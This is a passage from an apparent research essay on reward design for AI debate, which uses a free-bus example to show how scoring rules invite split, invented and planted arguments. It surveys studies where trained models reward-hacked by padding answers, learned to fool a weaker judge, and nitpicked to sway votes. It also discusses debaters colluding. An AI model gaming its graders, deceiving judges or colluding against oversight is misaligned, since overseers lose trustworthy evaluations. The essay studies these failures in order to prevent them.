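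Suppose B writes that the city's regional transport grant may depend on charging fares. The judge has never heard of such a condition and puts the chance at 5%. If the grant is worth $40 million a year and fares bring in $10 million, the expected loss is $2 million a year, a fifth of the fare income. The councillor would want to know about this, and the city's lawyer could settle the question in an afternoon. But B's reward is only 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. B would earn twenty times as much by adding another fragment of the lost fare income, which nobody doubts. Weighting rewards by plausibility therefore reduces the reward for inventing considerations but not for splitting them.

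The designer could also account for the stakes, so that a 5% chance of losing $40 million counts the same as a certain loss of $2 million. But debaters would then gain by exaggerating the stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $10 million, as much as the entire fare income. No judge can reliably tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion. American student debaters have long experience with arguments of this kind.

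### Speed and dropped arguments in student debate

In American policy debate, teams of two students argue for and against a government measure. If a team leaves an argument unanswered, the judge treats it as conceded and therefore true. *Easy Listening* (Sounding Out!, 2012), an essay by the former college debate director Justin Eckstein, explains that the more arguments a team makes, the more likely its opponents are to miss one. Debaters therefore learned to talk extremely fast, which they call spreading. Eckstein puts the fastest at up to 400 words a minute, although passive comprehension reaches its limit at around 210.

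The rule encouraged debaters to split their arguments. A student who wrote to the debate blog Decorabilia (2011) described opponents who made three main arguments with three or four subpoints each. When he did not answer every subpoint explicitly, judges who kept a written record of the arguments often voted on the ones he had missed. He had tried answering related subpoints together, but found that these replies were often too general. The blog's first suggestion was to speak faster and answer every subpoint, however briefly, if the judge could follow.

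It also encouraged far-fetched arguments. McCordick (2017), who debated for four years in high school, recalled claims that a new retirement program would trigger a nuclear war and that overcrowded prisons would destroy the ozone layer. Debaters preferred the most apocalyptic outcome they could find and cared little about its probability. A commenter on the article objected that nuclear war and climate change are real dangers and that debaters are often quick to expose an unreasonable doomsday scenario. The judge of a paid debate would also have difficulty telling which improbable points were reasonable.

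Debaters paid by the point have a more direct incentive to split arguments than student debaters do. A student gains from an extra argument mainly if the opponents fail to deal with it. Under the free-bus point values, a debater earns 1.5 points for each fragment that the judge credits, even if the opponent answers it well.

Complaints about fast speaking are much older than the modern formats. The 3NR's *Debaters Have Been Criticized For Speaking Too Fast For Over 100 Years* (2020) traces them to a 1918 article by Charles Lindsley, a professor at the University of Minnesota. The dropped-argument rule may have given debaters more reason to speak fast, but it probably isn't the only cause.

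One response was to create new formats. McCordick reports that an executive of Phillips Petroleum, which sponsored the national high-school league, watched a debate at the 1979 championship and complained that it was incomprehensible. The complaint led the league to introduce Lincoln-Douglas debate, which concentrated on questions of value and on persuasive speaking. Lincoln-Douglas soon became faster as well, and its arguments drifted away from the topics. In 2002 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, pressed the league to create Public Forum, a plain-spoken format that any reasonably informed person could judge. Fifteen years later McCordick still considered it by far the easiest kind of debate to follow, but thought it had become markedly faster. This is one former competitor's account, and it gives no measured speeds for the newer formats.

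Other organisers penalised speed directly. The National Forensic Association's *Lincoln-Douglas Debate* (2013), a set of rules for college students, called rapid-fire delivery "antithetical" to the purpose of the event. The association's *By-Laws* (2023) no longer include that sentence in the event's rules, but they encourage judges to warn a debater who speaks too fast and to give that debater a loss for ignoring the warning, even if they have otherwise won. Tournament rules published by the University of Lynchburg also let the judge give both debaters a loss if both ignore their warnings.

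Even with a penalty for speed, debaters have other reasons to multiply arguments. Under the 2023 by-laws, the side that opposes a proposal can attack it on several basic issues and needs to win only one of them. The by-laws forbid completely new lines of argument in the later speeches, but a fragment of an earlier point could pass as a clarification.

Top college policy debaters still have a strong incentive to make as many arguments as they can. The Spokesman-Review's *Meet the fast-talking students visiting Spokane from across the nation* describes this incentive at the National Debate Tournament in April 2025. The debate director of Gonzaga University, which hosted the tournament, estimated that the debaters spoke at 350 words a minute.

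In some formats, a dropped argument counts for less. Vancouver Debate's glossary entry *Concede (or "Concession")* explains that judges in World Schools debate, an international format, don't always grant an argument just because the other side failed to answer it. The team that made it has to explain why it was important and return to it in later speeches. Eckstein names World Schools as a style that still stresses public reasoning. This rule may have helped, but he doesn't link the two, and the formats differ in many other ways.

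Individual judges can do something similar without a new rule. In another comment below McCordick's article, a parent who had judged high-school debates for eight years blamed the judges for the fast talking, because no rule required them to value every argument equally. He said that he differed from the other judges in basing his decisions on rhetoric, logic and evidence, and that the debaters he saw still got more points for talking fast.

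## The case for paying only for what each point adds

B earns 4.5 for dividing the lost fare income into three because its reward in the free-bus debate depends on how many points the judge credits, whether or not the councillor learns anything more. On one view, this mismatch is the whole problem. Splitting, inventing and planting objections are sensible responses to a bad scoring rule. If the designer rewarded each point for what it adds, debaters would have no reason to use these tactics, and nobody would have to catch them doing so.

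There is good evidence from medicine that fixed rewards alone can make answers much worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on checklists in which each criterion earned a fixed share of the reward. Its score on such checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which ask whether an answer gets the decision right for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When each criterion's reward is fixed, a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much as a correct decision about emergency care, and it is much easier to produce.

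The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the scores were added up. They grouped related criteria, and a group earned its reward only if the answer met all of them. This recovered about a third of the loss, whereas cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none. A fuller version, which also cancelled a group's reward if the answer had a fault such as delaying urgent care, brought the physicians' score to 36.8 and the checklist score to 35.0. The untrained model had scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria, so the new scoring recovered only part of the loss.

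In the free-bus debate, a designer could likewise group fuel, wages and maintenance into one consideration worth 1.5. B could still mention all three, but would earn 1.5 for them in total instead of 4.5.

### A test borrowed from elections

The pricing view suggests testing for splitting by replacing one consideration in any transcript with several near-copies that together give the reader the same information. The total pay should not change. The free-bus point values fail this test, because the lost fare income and A's reply to it earn 2.5 together, while three fragments with a reply to each earn 7.5.

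Voting theory has a similar requirement, called independence of clones. Clones are candidates so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other. Suppose 55 residents prefer a new road to a new bus line and 45 prefer the bus line. They vote by the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it, so the road wins by 55 points to 45. Then somebody adds a second bus line, which everyone ranks just below the first. The road now gets 2 points from each of its 55 supporters, or 110. The first bus line gets 1 point from each of them and 2 from each of its own 45 supporters, so it wins with 145, even though nobody has changed their mind about the road or the first bus line.

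Nicolaus Tideman introduced the requirement in 1987. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) explains that removing one clone from the ballot must not change whether any candidate outside the group of clones wins, or whether some member of the group wins. Of the well-known voting rules Tideman examined, only the single transferable vote, which eliminates weak candidates and transfers their votes, passed. He therefore designed ranked pairs, which passed in all but a few situations, and he and Thomas Zavist later revised it to pass in those as well. Exact clones are rare in practice, and *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) extends the question to candidates that are nearly clones.

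The comparison shows that a scoring rule can be made immune to copies. In an election, the rankings on the ballots show which candidates are clones. But a debate transcript contains no such rankings, so somebody has to decide that fuel and wages are the same consideration.

Researchers in formal argumentation have tried to build that decision into the scoring. In a gradual semantics, each argument gets a strength that depends on the arguments attacking it. One common rule divides an argument's starting weight by 1 plus the total strength of its attackers. If A claims that the city can easily afford free buses and B makes one attack of strength 1, A's claim falls from 1 to 1/2. If B makes the same attack three times, it falls to 1/4.

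*Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*, by Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, proposed rules that account for such overlap. Amgoud and David later separated the calculation into steps in *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*. Their method first reduces the attackers' strengths according to how similar the attackers are, then combines those strengths and applies the result to the argument under attack. Three identical attacks can then count as one, and A's claim stays at 1/2. These methods mostly compare arguments written in formal logic. *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments* (2026) still describes applying them to ordinary language as an open research direction.

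### Who gets the credit for a repeated point

One trained system passes the near-copy test exactly. In *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which diagnoses a patient would receive at the next hospital visit. The model makes several attempts, each naming one diagnosis, and the reward for a correct diagnosis is divided by the number of attempts that name it. If three attempts correctly name diabetes and one correctly names high blood pressure, the first three earn 1/3 each and the last earns 1. The total is 2, the number of different correct diagnoses. The trained model recovered a larger share of patients' diagnoses than any other method in the comparison. The reward depends on recognising repeats, which a program can do with certainty here because diagnoses have standard codes.

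Dividing the credit equally would also give debaters a new reason to pad, because they could take credit from an opponent by repeating the opponent's argument. Suppose A raises access for poorer residents, an argument worth 1.5 points, and B restates it twice. Each of the three mentions then earns 0.5, so B takes 1 point from A, although the total hasn't changed.

The designer can prevent this by paying each contribution for the increase it causes. If *v*(*S*) is the value of the set of considerations *S* already in the transcript, a new point *x* earns

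*v*(*S* with *x*) − *v*(*S*).

A's point about access earns 1.5 and B's restatements earn 0. When each point earns only what it adds, the payments sum to the value of the final set, however many contributions the debaters make. The difficulty now is deciding what *v* should be.

### Matching points to a reference list

One option is to define *v* as the share of a reference list that the transcript covers. The system that Fu and colleagues trained to set out several perspectives works this way. A program measures the similarity between every perspective in a response and every perspective on the list. It accepts a pair only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity is at least 0.70, then removes both and looks for the next pair. It also hides the question's frequent words so that two perspectives on buses don't look alike merely because both mention buses.

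B's fragments about fuel, wages and maintenance would all be candidates for the one listed item about lost fare income. The one-to-one rule lets at most one of them match it, and the rest add nothing to coverage unless one happens to resemble a different item. On questions with five listed perspectives, the three-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 on the automatic coverage test when trained with the rule and 39.4 when trained without it.

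Removing the uniqueness part of the reward hardly changed coverage, but responses kept getting longer after the 20th training step. The researchers interpreted this as reward hacking, because the model was covering more by writing more. With the uniqueness reward, length stabilized without an explicit limit.

The uniqueness reward also had to stay small. Fu and colleagues capped the coverage reward at 1.5 and the uniqueness reward at 0.3. When they weighted the two equally, the score on five-perspective questions fell from 54.6 to 43.7, while the measured share of unique perspectives rose only from 97.7% to 99.0%. The free-bus point values, which give 0.5 for novelty and 1 for coverage, may therefore put too much weight on novelty, although the two systems define it differently.

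A trained model with eight billion parameters averaged 47.2 on the coverage test, compared with 39.2 for GPT-5.4, a much larger model prompted for multiple perspectives. On a separate benchmark of social and political questions, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441 to the smaller model's 0.428.

This reward is better at discouraging split points than invented ones. Suppose a response about free buses contains five perspectives, one of which restates another. Four of the five are distinct, so its uniqueness is 0.8. If the model adds five distinct but implausible perspectives, such as the ruin of the city's shoe shops, nine of the ten are distinct and uniqueness rises to 0.9. The reward for uniqueness increases in steps, from 0.1 at a uniqueness of 0.8 to 0.2 at 0.9, so the five bad perspectives double this part of the reward. They don't lower coverage, because the program leaves out unmatched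 perspectives.

The model would earn even more, 0.3, by deleting the restatement, which would raise uniqueness to 1. But a response that already has no repeats can add implausible perspectives without lowering its reward, and each is another chance to match something on the list. A judge model that rated the responses on factuality, clarity and three other qualities preferred the trained models to untrained ones asked for multiple perspectives. The trained models therefore probably did not fill their answers with nonsense, although neither the coverage reward nor the uniqueness reward would have prevented it.

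### Charging for unnecessary sentences

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with FORK, a reward that penalizes useless material. FORK starts with the usual coverage score, the weighted share of rubric items that a response satisfies. It then checks each sentence of the response.

Each rubric item has one unit of credit, which the sentences that address it share equally. If three sentences address the same item, each gets 1/3, and a sentence that addresses several items adds up its shares. A judge model sets a minimum credit for the response, and sentences below it count as unnecessary. The judge also decides whether each sentence is factually correct. Precision, *P*, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. With coverage *R*, the reward is the weighted harmonic mean

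(1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*),

where a *β* above 1 gives more weight to coverage. With *β* = 1, this is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

In this example, the rubric contains the four honest free-bus considerations with equal weights. We assume that a necessary sentence needs at least half a unit of credit and that the judge finds no factual errors.

| Transcript | Coverage | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
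| Four considerations, one sentence each | 1 | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| The same, without crowding | 0.75 | 3/3 | 0.86 |
| The four, with lost fares split into three sentences | 1 | 3/6 | 0.67 |
| The four, plus five invented considerations | 1 | 4/9 | 0.62 |

Splitting and inventing now both reduce the reward. For splitting, this goes further than the near-copy test, which requires only that the total stay the same. But the result depends on the minimum credit. If the judge set it at 0.3, all three fragments would count as necessary and splitting would not reduce the reward.

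Ryu and colleagues tested the reward by training a seven-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions. They compared FORK with several versions of the coverage reward, including OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria at every training step. They also tried a holistic preference reward, which doesn't score points individually. For this reward, a judge compares the new response with one from the untrained model, considering coverage, necessity and correctness, and gives 1 if the new response is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse.

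GPT-5.4 then graded the trained models on 1,391 new questions. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred a trained model's response to the untrained model's.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Plain coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
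| Holistic preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (*β* = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Plain coverage training produced answers 2.6 times as long as FORK's, and GPT-5.4 almost always preferred the untrained model's answers to these longer ones. FORK's coverage was about three percentage points lower, but its precision was twice as high. Setting *β* to 1.25 recovered the lost coverage while keeping precision at 49.0%.

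How FORK measures necessity seems to matter. Having the judge decide directly whether each sentence was necessary, without sharing out credit, gave a win rate of 44.0%. Adding two rubric items that asked for a necessary and a correct response gave a win rate of only 4.3%. A model can easily make up for failing two items on a long list by satisfying others.

The case for rewarding each point separately is weaker when FORK is compared with holistic preference, which uses a single overall judgement. Holistic preference achieved nearly the same win rate as FORK, and with a differently worded judge prompt it was slightly ahead on HealthBench, a separate set of health questions, by 89.4% to 88.6%. FORK had a clearer advantage in coverage, leading by five percentage points on the medical test. That would matter to a councillor who wants to see all the considerations, but someone who only wants a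 better answer may not need each point to be rewarded separately.

Debates about free buses would also be harder to score than medical answers. FORK's judge can check whether a drug causes drowsiness, but it can hardly check whether free travel would leave the shoe shops without customers. Even in this study, the judge agreed only moderately with stronger models about what was necessary.

### Making a planted objection earn nothing

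Neither system says how to pay for rebuttals. The potential-based bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed, which would have stopped the simulated cyclist from profiting by riding in circles, offers a way. If Φ(*s*) is the potential, or fixed value, of a state *s*, the bonus for moving to the next state *s′* is

*γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where *γ* is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

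With *γ* = 1, the bonuses over a debate that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ add up to

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the first and last potentials. With a smaller *γ*, the intermediate terms of the discounted sum cancel in the same way.

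For rebuttals, let the potential be minus the number of unanswered points in the transcript. When A raises the objection that passengers would forget how to handle money, the number goes from 0 to 1 and A loses 1. When A answers it, the number returns to 0 and A gains 1. A therefore gains nothing overall, however often it repeats these two moves. Two debaters who plant weak points for each other to answer also gain nothing, since each loses 1 for the point it plants and gains 1 for the one it answers.

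Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a bonus of this form never changes which behaviour is best under the original reward, and that no other form can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task. A designer of paid debates may not want so strong a guarantee. In a task that ends, it requires the final state to have a potential of 0, which cancels any debt for unanswered points. The bonus may then help a model learn faster, but it can't make answering worthwhile if the original reward doesn't.

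A designer who does want to encourage answers can keep the deduction for unanswered points at the end of the debate, so that ending with two unanswered points lowers the score by 2. This gives up the guarantee at the final step but still removes the gain from loops. It is also easy to apply when training scores only the finished transcript, because the designer can subtract 1 for each unanswered point.

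Either way, a strong objection scores no better than a weak one. Suppose A raises the lost fare income, loses 1, then answers it successfully and gains 1. A has given the councillor an important consideration and a good reply but earned nothing. If only four in ten replies to that objection succeed, as assumed earlier, and the debt stays in place, A loses 0.6 on average and would do better not to raise it.

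Discovery therefore needs its own reward. But if the designer restores the 1.5 for any new consideration that the judge credits, A earns 0.9 on average from the fare objection and 1.5 from the weaker one about handling money. The gap of 0.6 is the same as under the original point values, so the potential has removed the reward for going round the loop without changing which objection earns more. That changes only if the discovery reward depends on whether a consideration is worth raising, as the lost fare income is and the loss of practice with money isn't. With 1.5 for the first and nothing for the second, A earns 0.9 on average from the fare objection and 0 from the other.

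### What a reference list leaves out

A reference list can make that distinction. It includes lost fare income but not the claim that passengers will forget how to handle money, so only the first earns a discovery reward. But a good consideration missing from the list earns none.

B's point that the regional transport grant may depend on charging fares is a good example. Unless the list includes that condition, the point earns no coverage. Under FORK it also lowers precision, because it is a sentence that addresses no rubric item. Adding it to the four honest considerations reduces precision to 4/5 and the reward from 1.00 to 0.89. Adding the invented claim that shoe shops would be ruined has the same effect, because FORK penalizes every point the rubric doesn't anticipate, whether or not it is invented.

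This is the main objection to the pricing view, and it is more serious for some questions than others. Many people have argued about free buses, so a careful list would probably contain most of what matters. But for a decision nobody has faced before, the most valuable point may be missing from the list.

A defender could reply that the list is needed only in training. The designer can choose questions that experts have studied thoroughly, pay debaters for covering the experts' considerations, and then use the trained debaters on new questions. A consideration can be on the experts' list and still be new to the transcript, so training would reward debaters for finding points that are hard to find. Fu and colleagues offer some support for this. On the separate benchmark, which covered matters outside the training data, their eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.428 after training, compared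 with 0.337 for the untrained version when it was asked for several perspectives. Training the model to cover known views also helped on new questions, but the benchmark too measures coverage of opinions that people had already expressed, so it can't show whether the model would find the condition attached to the grant.

Unlisted points could also earn reduced credit. Ryu and colleagues describe a reward for video captions that gives reduced credit, up to a limit, for details that are visible in the video but missing from the reference caption. A limit would also work in debate. If unlisted points earned 0.3 each and at most 0.6 per transcript, inventing twenty would earn no more than inventing two. But a checker can verify a caption detail by watching the video, whereas B's claim about the grant might take a lawyer to settle.

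### Lists that change during training

A more ambitious reply is to let the list change. In an evolving rubric, a model compares responses during training and writes new criteria from what it finds. If B mentions the grant and the model identifies it as important, the model adds the condition to the list, and later debaters can earn the reward for it.

B itself gains only if the system rescores the transcript in which the point first appeared. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of rescoring to train a model that writes video scripts. It replaces a criterion only when every script in the current group has received full marks for it, because the criterion then raises every score equally and no longer affects training. A judge scores the same scripts on the replacement criteria before the model learns from those scripts.

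The method raised the average quality score from 71.98 with fixed rubrics to 75.80 when the replacement criteria targeted flaws in the current scripts, but only to 73.96 when they described desirable qualities. In a debate, a criterion against repeating the fare argument would target a flaw, while one rewarding the grant point would describe a desirable quality. These results are therefore more encouraging about catching padding than about rewarding discovery.

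Changing the list can also make training worse. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods of evolving rubrics to the same task, and both scored below the corresponding fixed rubrics (70.37 against 71.98, and 71.61 against 72.81). In a medical experiment by Ryu and colleagues, OnlineRubrics beat plain coverage training on both coverage and win rate, but its answers were nearly as long. Adding criteria helped the model cover more but gave it little reason to leave anything out.

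A designer can also improve the list before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write seriously flawed responses that satisfied every criterion, and another revise the rubric to catch them. The revised criteria must not overlap, so that a response isn't rewarded twice for the same property. Models trained on the resulting rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. In the free buses debate, such an attack might produce a transcript full of fragments and planted objections, and the repair would add criteria against them. The attack would not be especially likely to turn up the condition attached to the grant, because it looks for bad responses that score well, not good ones that score too low, such as a transcript that includes the grant point.

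With an evolving list, debaters can also influence the rewards for their own points. If B often writes about shoe shops and the comparison model misclassifies the point as a useful addition, it joins the list too. Every debater who repeats it then earns the full coverage reward, which a fixed list would never have given, and under FORK the sentence counts as necessary.

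## The case for paying an opponent to expose weak points

A reference list or scoring formula that a designer writes before the debate starts is a fixed source of reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that, with enough training, a model will find the flaws in any such source, however intelligent, unless the designer adds something to prevent it. They suggest adding an opponent that also learns. When one debater discovers a trick that earns points, the other has a reason to learn how to expose it.

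An opponent in the free-bus debate could expose several kinds of fault. If A claims that B predicted bankruptcy, B can quote its own sentence about lost fare income. If B splits that loss into separate points about fuel, wages and maintenance, A can point out that one new parking charge would answer all three. If B predicts the ruin of the shoe shops, A can ask why anyone should expect it. And if A answers only the poor argument in the local paper, B can earn 1.5 by raising the better objection that A left out. The designer doesn't have to anticipate each fault, and the judge only has to check the ones an opponent has pointed out.

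An opponent can also be fairer to good points that nobody anticipated. Under FORK, B's point about the transport grant lowers the reward because it matches no item in the rubric. An opponent would have to find a flaw in the point itself, which may be impossible if the grant really does depend on charging fares.

This works only if the opponent gains from exposing the weak points. Under the original point values, B loses nothing when A keeps its 1.5 points, so B has no reason to discourage A from planting more.

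### Paying each debater the difference

The designer can instead set each debater's reward to its own score minus its opponent's. In the honest transcript both debaters score 4, so each gets 0. If they trade weak points for each other to rebut, each scores 2.5 per exchange and again gets 0. The game is now zero-sum, so no trade can benefit both debaters.

The designer then has to train each role on its own reward, because the total reward never changes. Two models that already tended to cooperate could still avoid exposing each other's weak points. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge this risk but expect training to start from models that don't collude and to reward whichever debater attacks.

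Difference scoring alone doesn't stop a debater from planting weak points. If A plants one, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1 for the rebuttal, so A gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Either debater can gain 0.5 this way no matter what the other does, so both may keep planting until they run out of room. They would then finish level, and the councillor would get a transcript full of weak points.

B also still gains more by splitting an argument. If B raises the lost fare income once and A rebuts it, B gains 0.5. If B splits it into three points and A rebuts each, B gains 4.5 − 3 = 1.5.

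### Withdrawing pay for rebutted points

A stricter rule also cancels the reward for a point once the judge accepts a rebuttal of it. A's planted point then earns nothing, B earns 1 for the rebuttal, and A ends up with 0 − 1 = −1.

Withdrawing pay would not be enough without difference scoring. If each debater kept its own score, two debaters trading weak points would each lose the pay for the point but keep 1 for the reply. They could repeat that exchange for as long as the judge accepted it.

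The designer must also stop rewarding debaters for rebutting their own objections. Otherwise A can plant an objection, lose the 1.5 when it rebuts it, and still collect 1 for the rebuttal. The table shows how much the debater who raises the weak points gains under each rule if every rebuttal succeeds.

| Tactic | Original values | Difference scoring | Difference scoring and withdrawn pay | The same, with self-rebuttal unpaid |
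|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a point that the opponent rebuts | +1.5 | +0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Trade weak points | +2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant a point and rebut it oneself | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Split a point in three, each part rebutted by the opponent | +4.5 | +1.5 | −3 | −3 |

The rules in the last column also make a strong objection worth more than a weak one, which the potential-based bonus could not do without a reference list. Suppose, as before, that the judge accepts four in ten replies to the objection about lost fare income and every reply to the one about handling money. A successful reply takes away the 1.5 points earned for raising the objection and gives the opponent 1, a swing of 2.5. Raising the fare objection is therefore worth 1.5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.5 on average, while raising the one about handling money is worth 1.5 − 2.5 = −1.

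Paying B to expose weak points only works if B may attack points that help its own side. When A plants the objection that passengers would forget how to handle money, it is an objection to free buses, which B opposes. A would lose its 1.5 by answering the objection, so A leaves it unanswered. B therefore has to be paid to say that an argument against free buses is silly. If the rules let B rebut only arguments in favour of free buses, A would keep its pay for the objection.

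To deter splitting, the judge must also accept "this repeats an earlier point" as a successful rebuttal. Fares do help to pay the drivers, so A may be unable to rebut that fragment in the ordinary way. Under this rule, if B splits the lost fare income into three points and A challenges the two repeats, B keeps 1.5 for the first and loses 1 for each of the others, ending with −0.5. B would have earned 1.5 by making the point once.

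### Why debaters would avoid risky points

Under these rules a new point gains its author 1.5 if it survives and costs 1 if it doesn't. If *q* is the probability that the opponent rebuts it successfully, its average value is

1.5(1 − *q*) − *q* = 1.5 − 2.5*q*.

A debater scores higher on average by leaving out any point that has more than a 60% chance of being successfully rebutted. Suppose B knows about the possible condition on the transport grant, but thinks A has an 80% chance of persuading the judge that it is far-fetched. B's expected score from raising it is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so B leaves it out, and the councillor never hears about a risk with an expected cost of $2 million a year. With difference scoring alone, B would have gained at least 0.5 by mentioning it.

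Debaters would also become less candid. A might raise the lost fare income itself and reply that the city would save the expense of selling and checking tickets. If the judge accepts that reply, A gets nothing for either sentence. A would earn 1.5 by raising the objection without the reply, as long as B didn't attack the objection. The designer could let A keep the 1.5 after answering its own objection, but then a planted objection with a reply would also earn 1.5.

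The honest transcript shows a further problem. The judge accepted A's reply on budget cost and B's reply on car traffic, so the debaters would lose their pay for both points, even though the councillor needs to know about them. Saving the expense of tickets offsets some of the lost fares, but the lost fares are still a fair point. A narrower rule would withdraw pay only when the opponent showed that a point was distorted, repeated or unsupported. The judge would then have to identify the kind of rebuttal, which is harder than deciding whether the rebuttal is good.

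Attackers also need a deterrent against frivolous challenges. Each successful challenge is worth 2.5 to A, because A gains 1 and B loses 1.5. If failed challenges carry no penalty, A should challenge everything B writes and hope that the judge sometimes makes a mistake. With a penalty of 1 for each failure, a challenge with probability *p* of success would be worthwhile only if 2.5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above about 29%. A higher penalty would prevent more frivolous challenges but would also leave more doubtful points unchallenged.

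### What game theory says about honest disclosure

Nobody appears to have tested these pay rules, but a theory exists of what debaters do when only their surviving arguments count. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) combines a formal model of argument with mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people have no reason to mislead.

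In their model, each agent has a set of arguments it could make and chooses which to reveal. Some arguments defeat others. The mechanism first accepts every revealed argument that nothing defeats and rejects whatever those arguments defeat. It then sets both groups aside and repeats the process with the rest. If every remaining argument still has a defeater, it rejects them all.

Each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. This closely resembles withdrawn pay, since a defeated argument is worth nothing to its author. The model has no separate reward for defeating another agent's argument.

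Agents can sometimes gain by hiding what they know. Rahwan and Larson give an example with three agents, which translates into a free-bus debate with a third debater, C.

| Debater | Argument | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| A | Poorer residents could take the bus to work | |
| A | Older residents could take the bus to the hospital | |
| C | The buses would be too full to board | Both arguments above |
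| B | The city has ordered forty more buses | C's argument |
| A | The city has cancelled the order | B's argument |

If everybody reveals everything, the mechanism accepts the cancellation and rejects the order. It then accepts C's argument about full buses, which defeats A's two arguments about access, so A ends with one accepted argument. If A keeps quiet about the cancellation, the mechanism accepts the order and rejects C's argument. A then ends with two accepted arguments instead of one, and the councillor wrongly believes that forty buses are on their way.

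Rahwan and Larson prove that an agent's best strategy is to reveal all its arguments, whatever other agents reveal, if none of those arguments directly or indirectly defeats another. One argument indirectly defeats another when an odd number of defeats leads from the first to the second. In the example, three defeats lead from the cancellation to A's arguments about access, so A's set doesn't meet the condition. They also use this example to prove a converse, that the mechanism can't guarantee honesty is best without the condition.

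A debater who plants an objection to rebut it breaks the condition, because it holds both an argument and the argument that defeats it. Suppose A plants two objections, that passengers would forget how to handle money and that children would never learn to count change. One reply, that people still pay in shops, defeats both. If A reveals all three, only the reply survives and A has one accepted argument. If A withholds the reply, both silly objections survive and A has two, unless somebody else answers them. The theorem therefore does not apply to planted objections. In the model, as when pay is withdrawn, A has an incentive to leave them unanswered and hope that the opponent does too.

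The theorem also assumes that agents don't invent arguments, because an outside verifier checks whether each agent could really make the arguments it presents and expels any agent caught making them up. Rahwan and Larson compare this to a court discrediting a witness who commits perjury. Such a verifier might catch B inventing a strike in the next town, but it would have little to check in a prediction about shoe shops.

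Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, later dropped the verifier and let agents lie. Instead of assuming that agents want as many arguments accepted as possible, which they called rare in practice, they gave each agent a single focal argument that it wanted accepted. Rewarding coverage would deliberately create the preference they set aside. Their focal argument is closer to the position a debater defends when the judge picks a winner.

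Honesty is then the best strategy if none of the agent's own arguments directly or indirectly defeats its focal argument, and no argument the agent could invent directly or indirectly defends it. The second condition is very hard to meet in a debate held in ordinary language, because whatever A says in favour of free buses, B can usually invent something that would count against it if it were true. An opponent therefore has to get the judge to reject the inventions, and only experiments can show whether trained opponents do so.

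### What a trained critic added

The best experiment so far is the mathematics study by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in which a model trained alone learned to impersonate the judge. For the debate version, they trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash model to play both Alice and Bob. Alice solved a competition-style problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether her final answer was right. The judge voted eight times, and each player's reward was its share of the votes. The reward didn't depend on the answer key, so the researchers could use the key to check whether the judge was being fooled.

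Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob present, compared with 72.6% for the model trained alone. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the opponent closed about 45% of the gap between training alone and training on correct answers. The researchers estimate a more than 99% probability that debate's peak was higher than that of the model trained alone, but they say their method overstates the certainty because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

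They consider the two-point gain less important than what happened after the peak. Without Bob, accuracy fell as Alice learned to fool the judge, whose written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held steady. This stability matters a great deal for questions such as free buses, where a designer would have no way to tell when to stop training.

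Some evidence suggests that the critic had to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary runs, training the solver against a critic that did not learn, or in debates that could end in a draw, worked no better than training it alone. This favours a trained opponent over a fixed check. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton also cite an experiment that imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the best, in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

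### Critics that attacked the judge's weaknesses

Some of Bob's criticism identified steps that Alice had skipped or claims she had not justified. Some was nitpicking, such as asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, one of which told him to confirm correct solutions, but he ended up behaving the same way under both because his reward rose whenever the judge voted against Alice. Instructions to make only fair challenges would probably have as little effect on a debater who is rewarded by the point.

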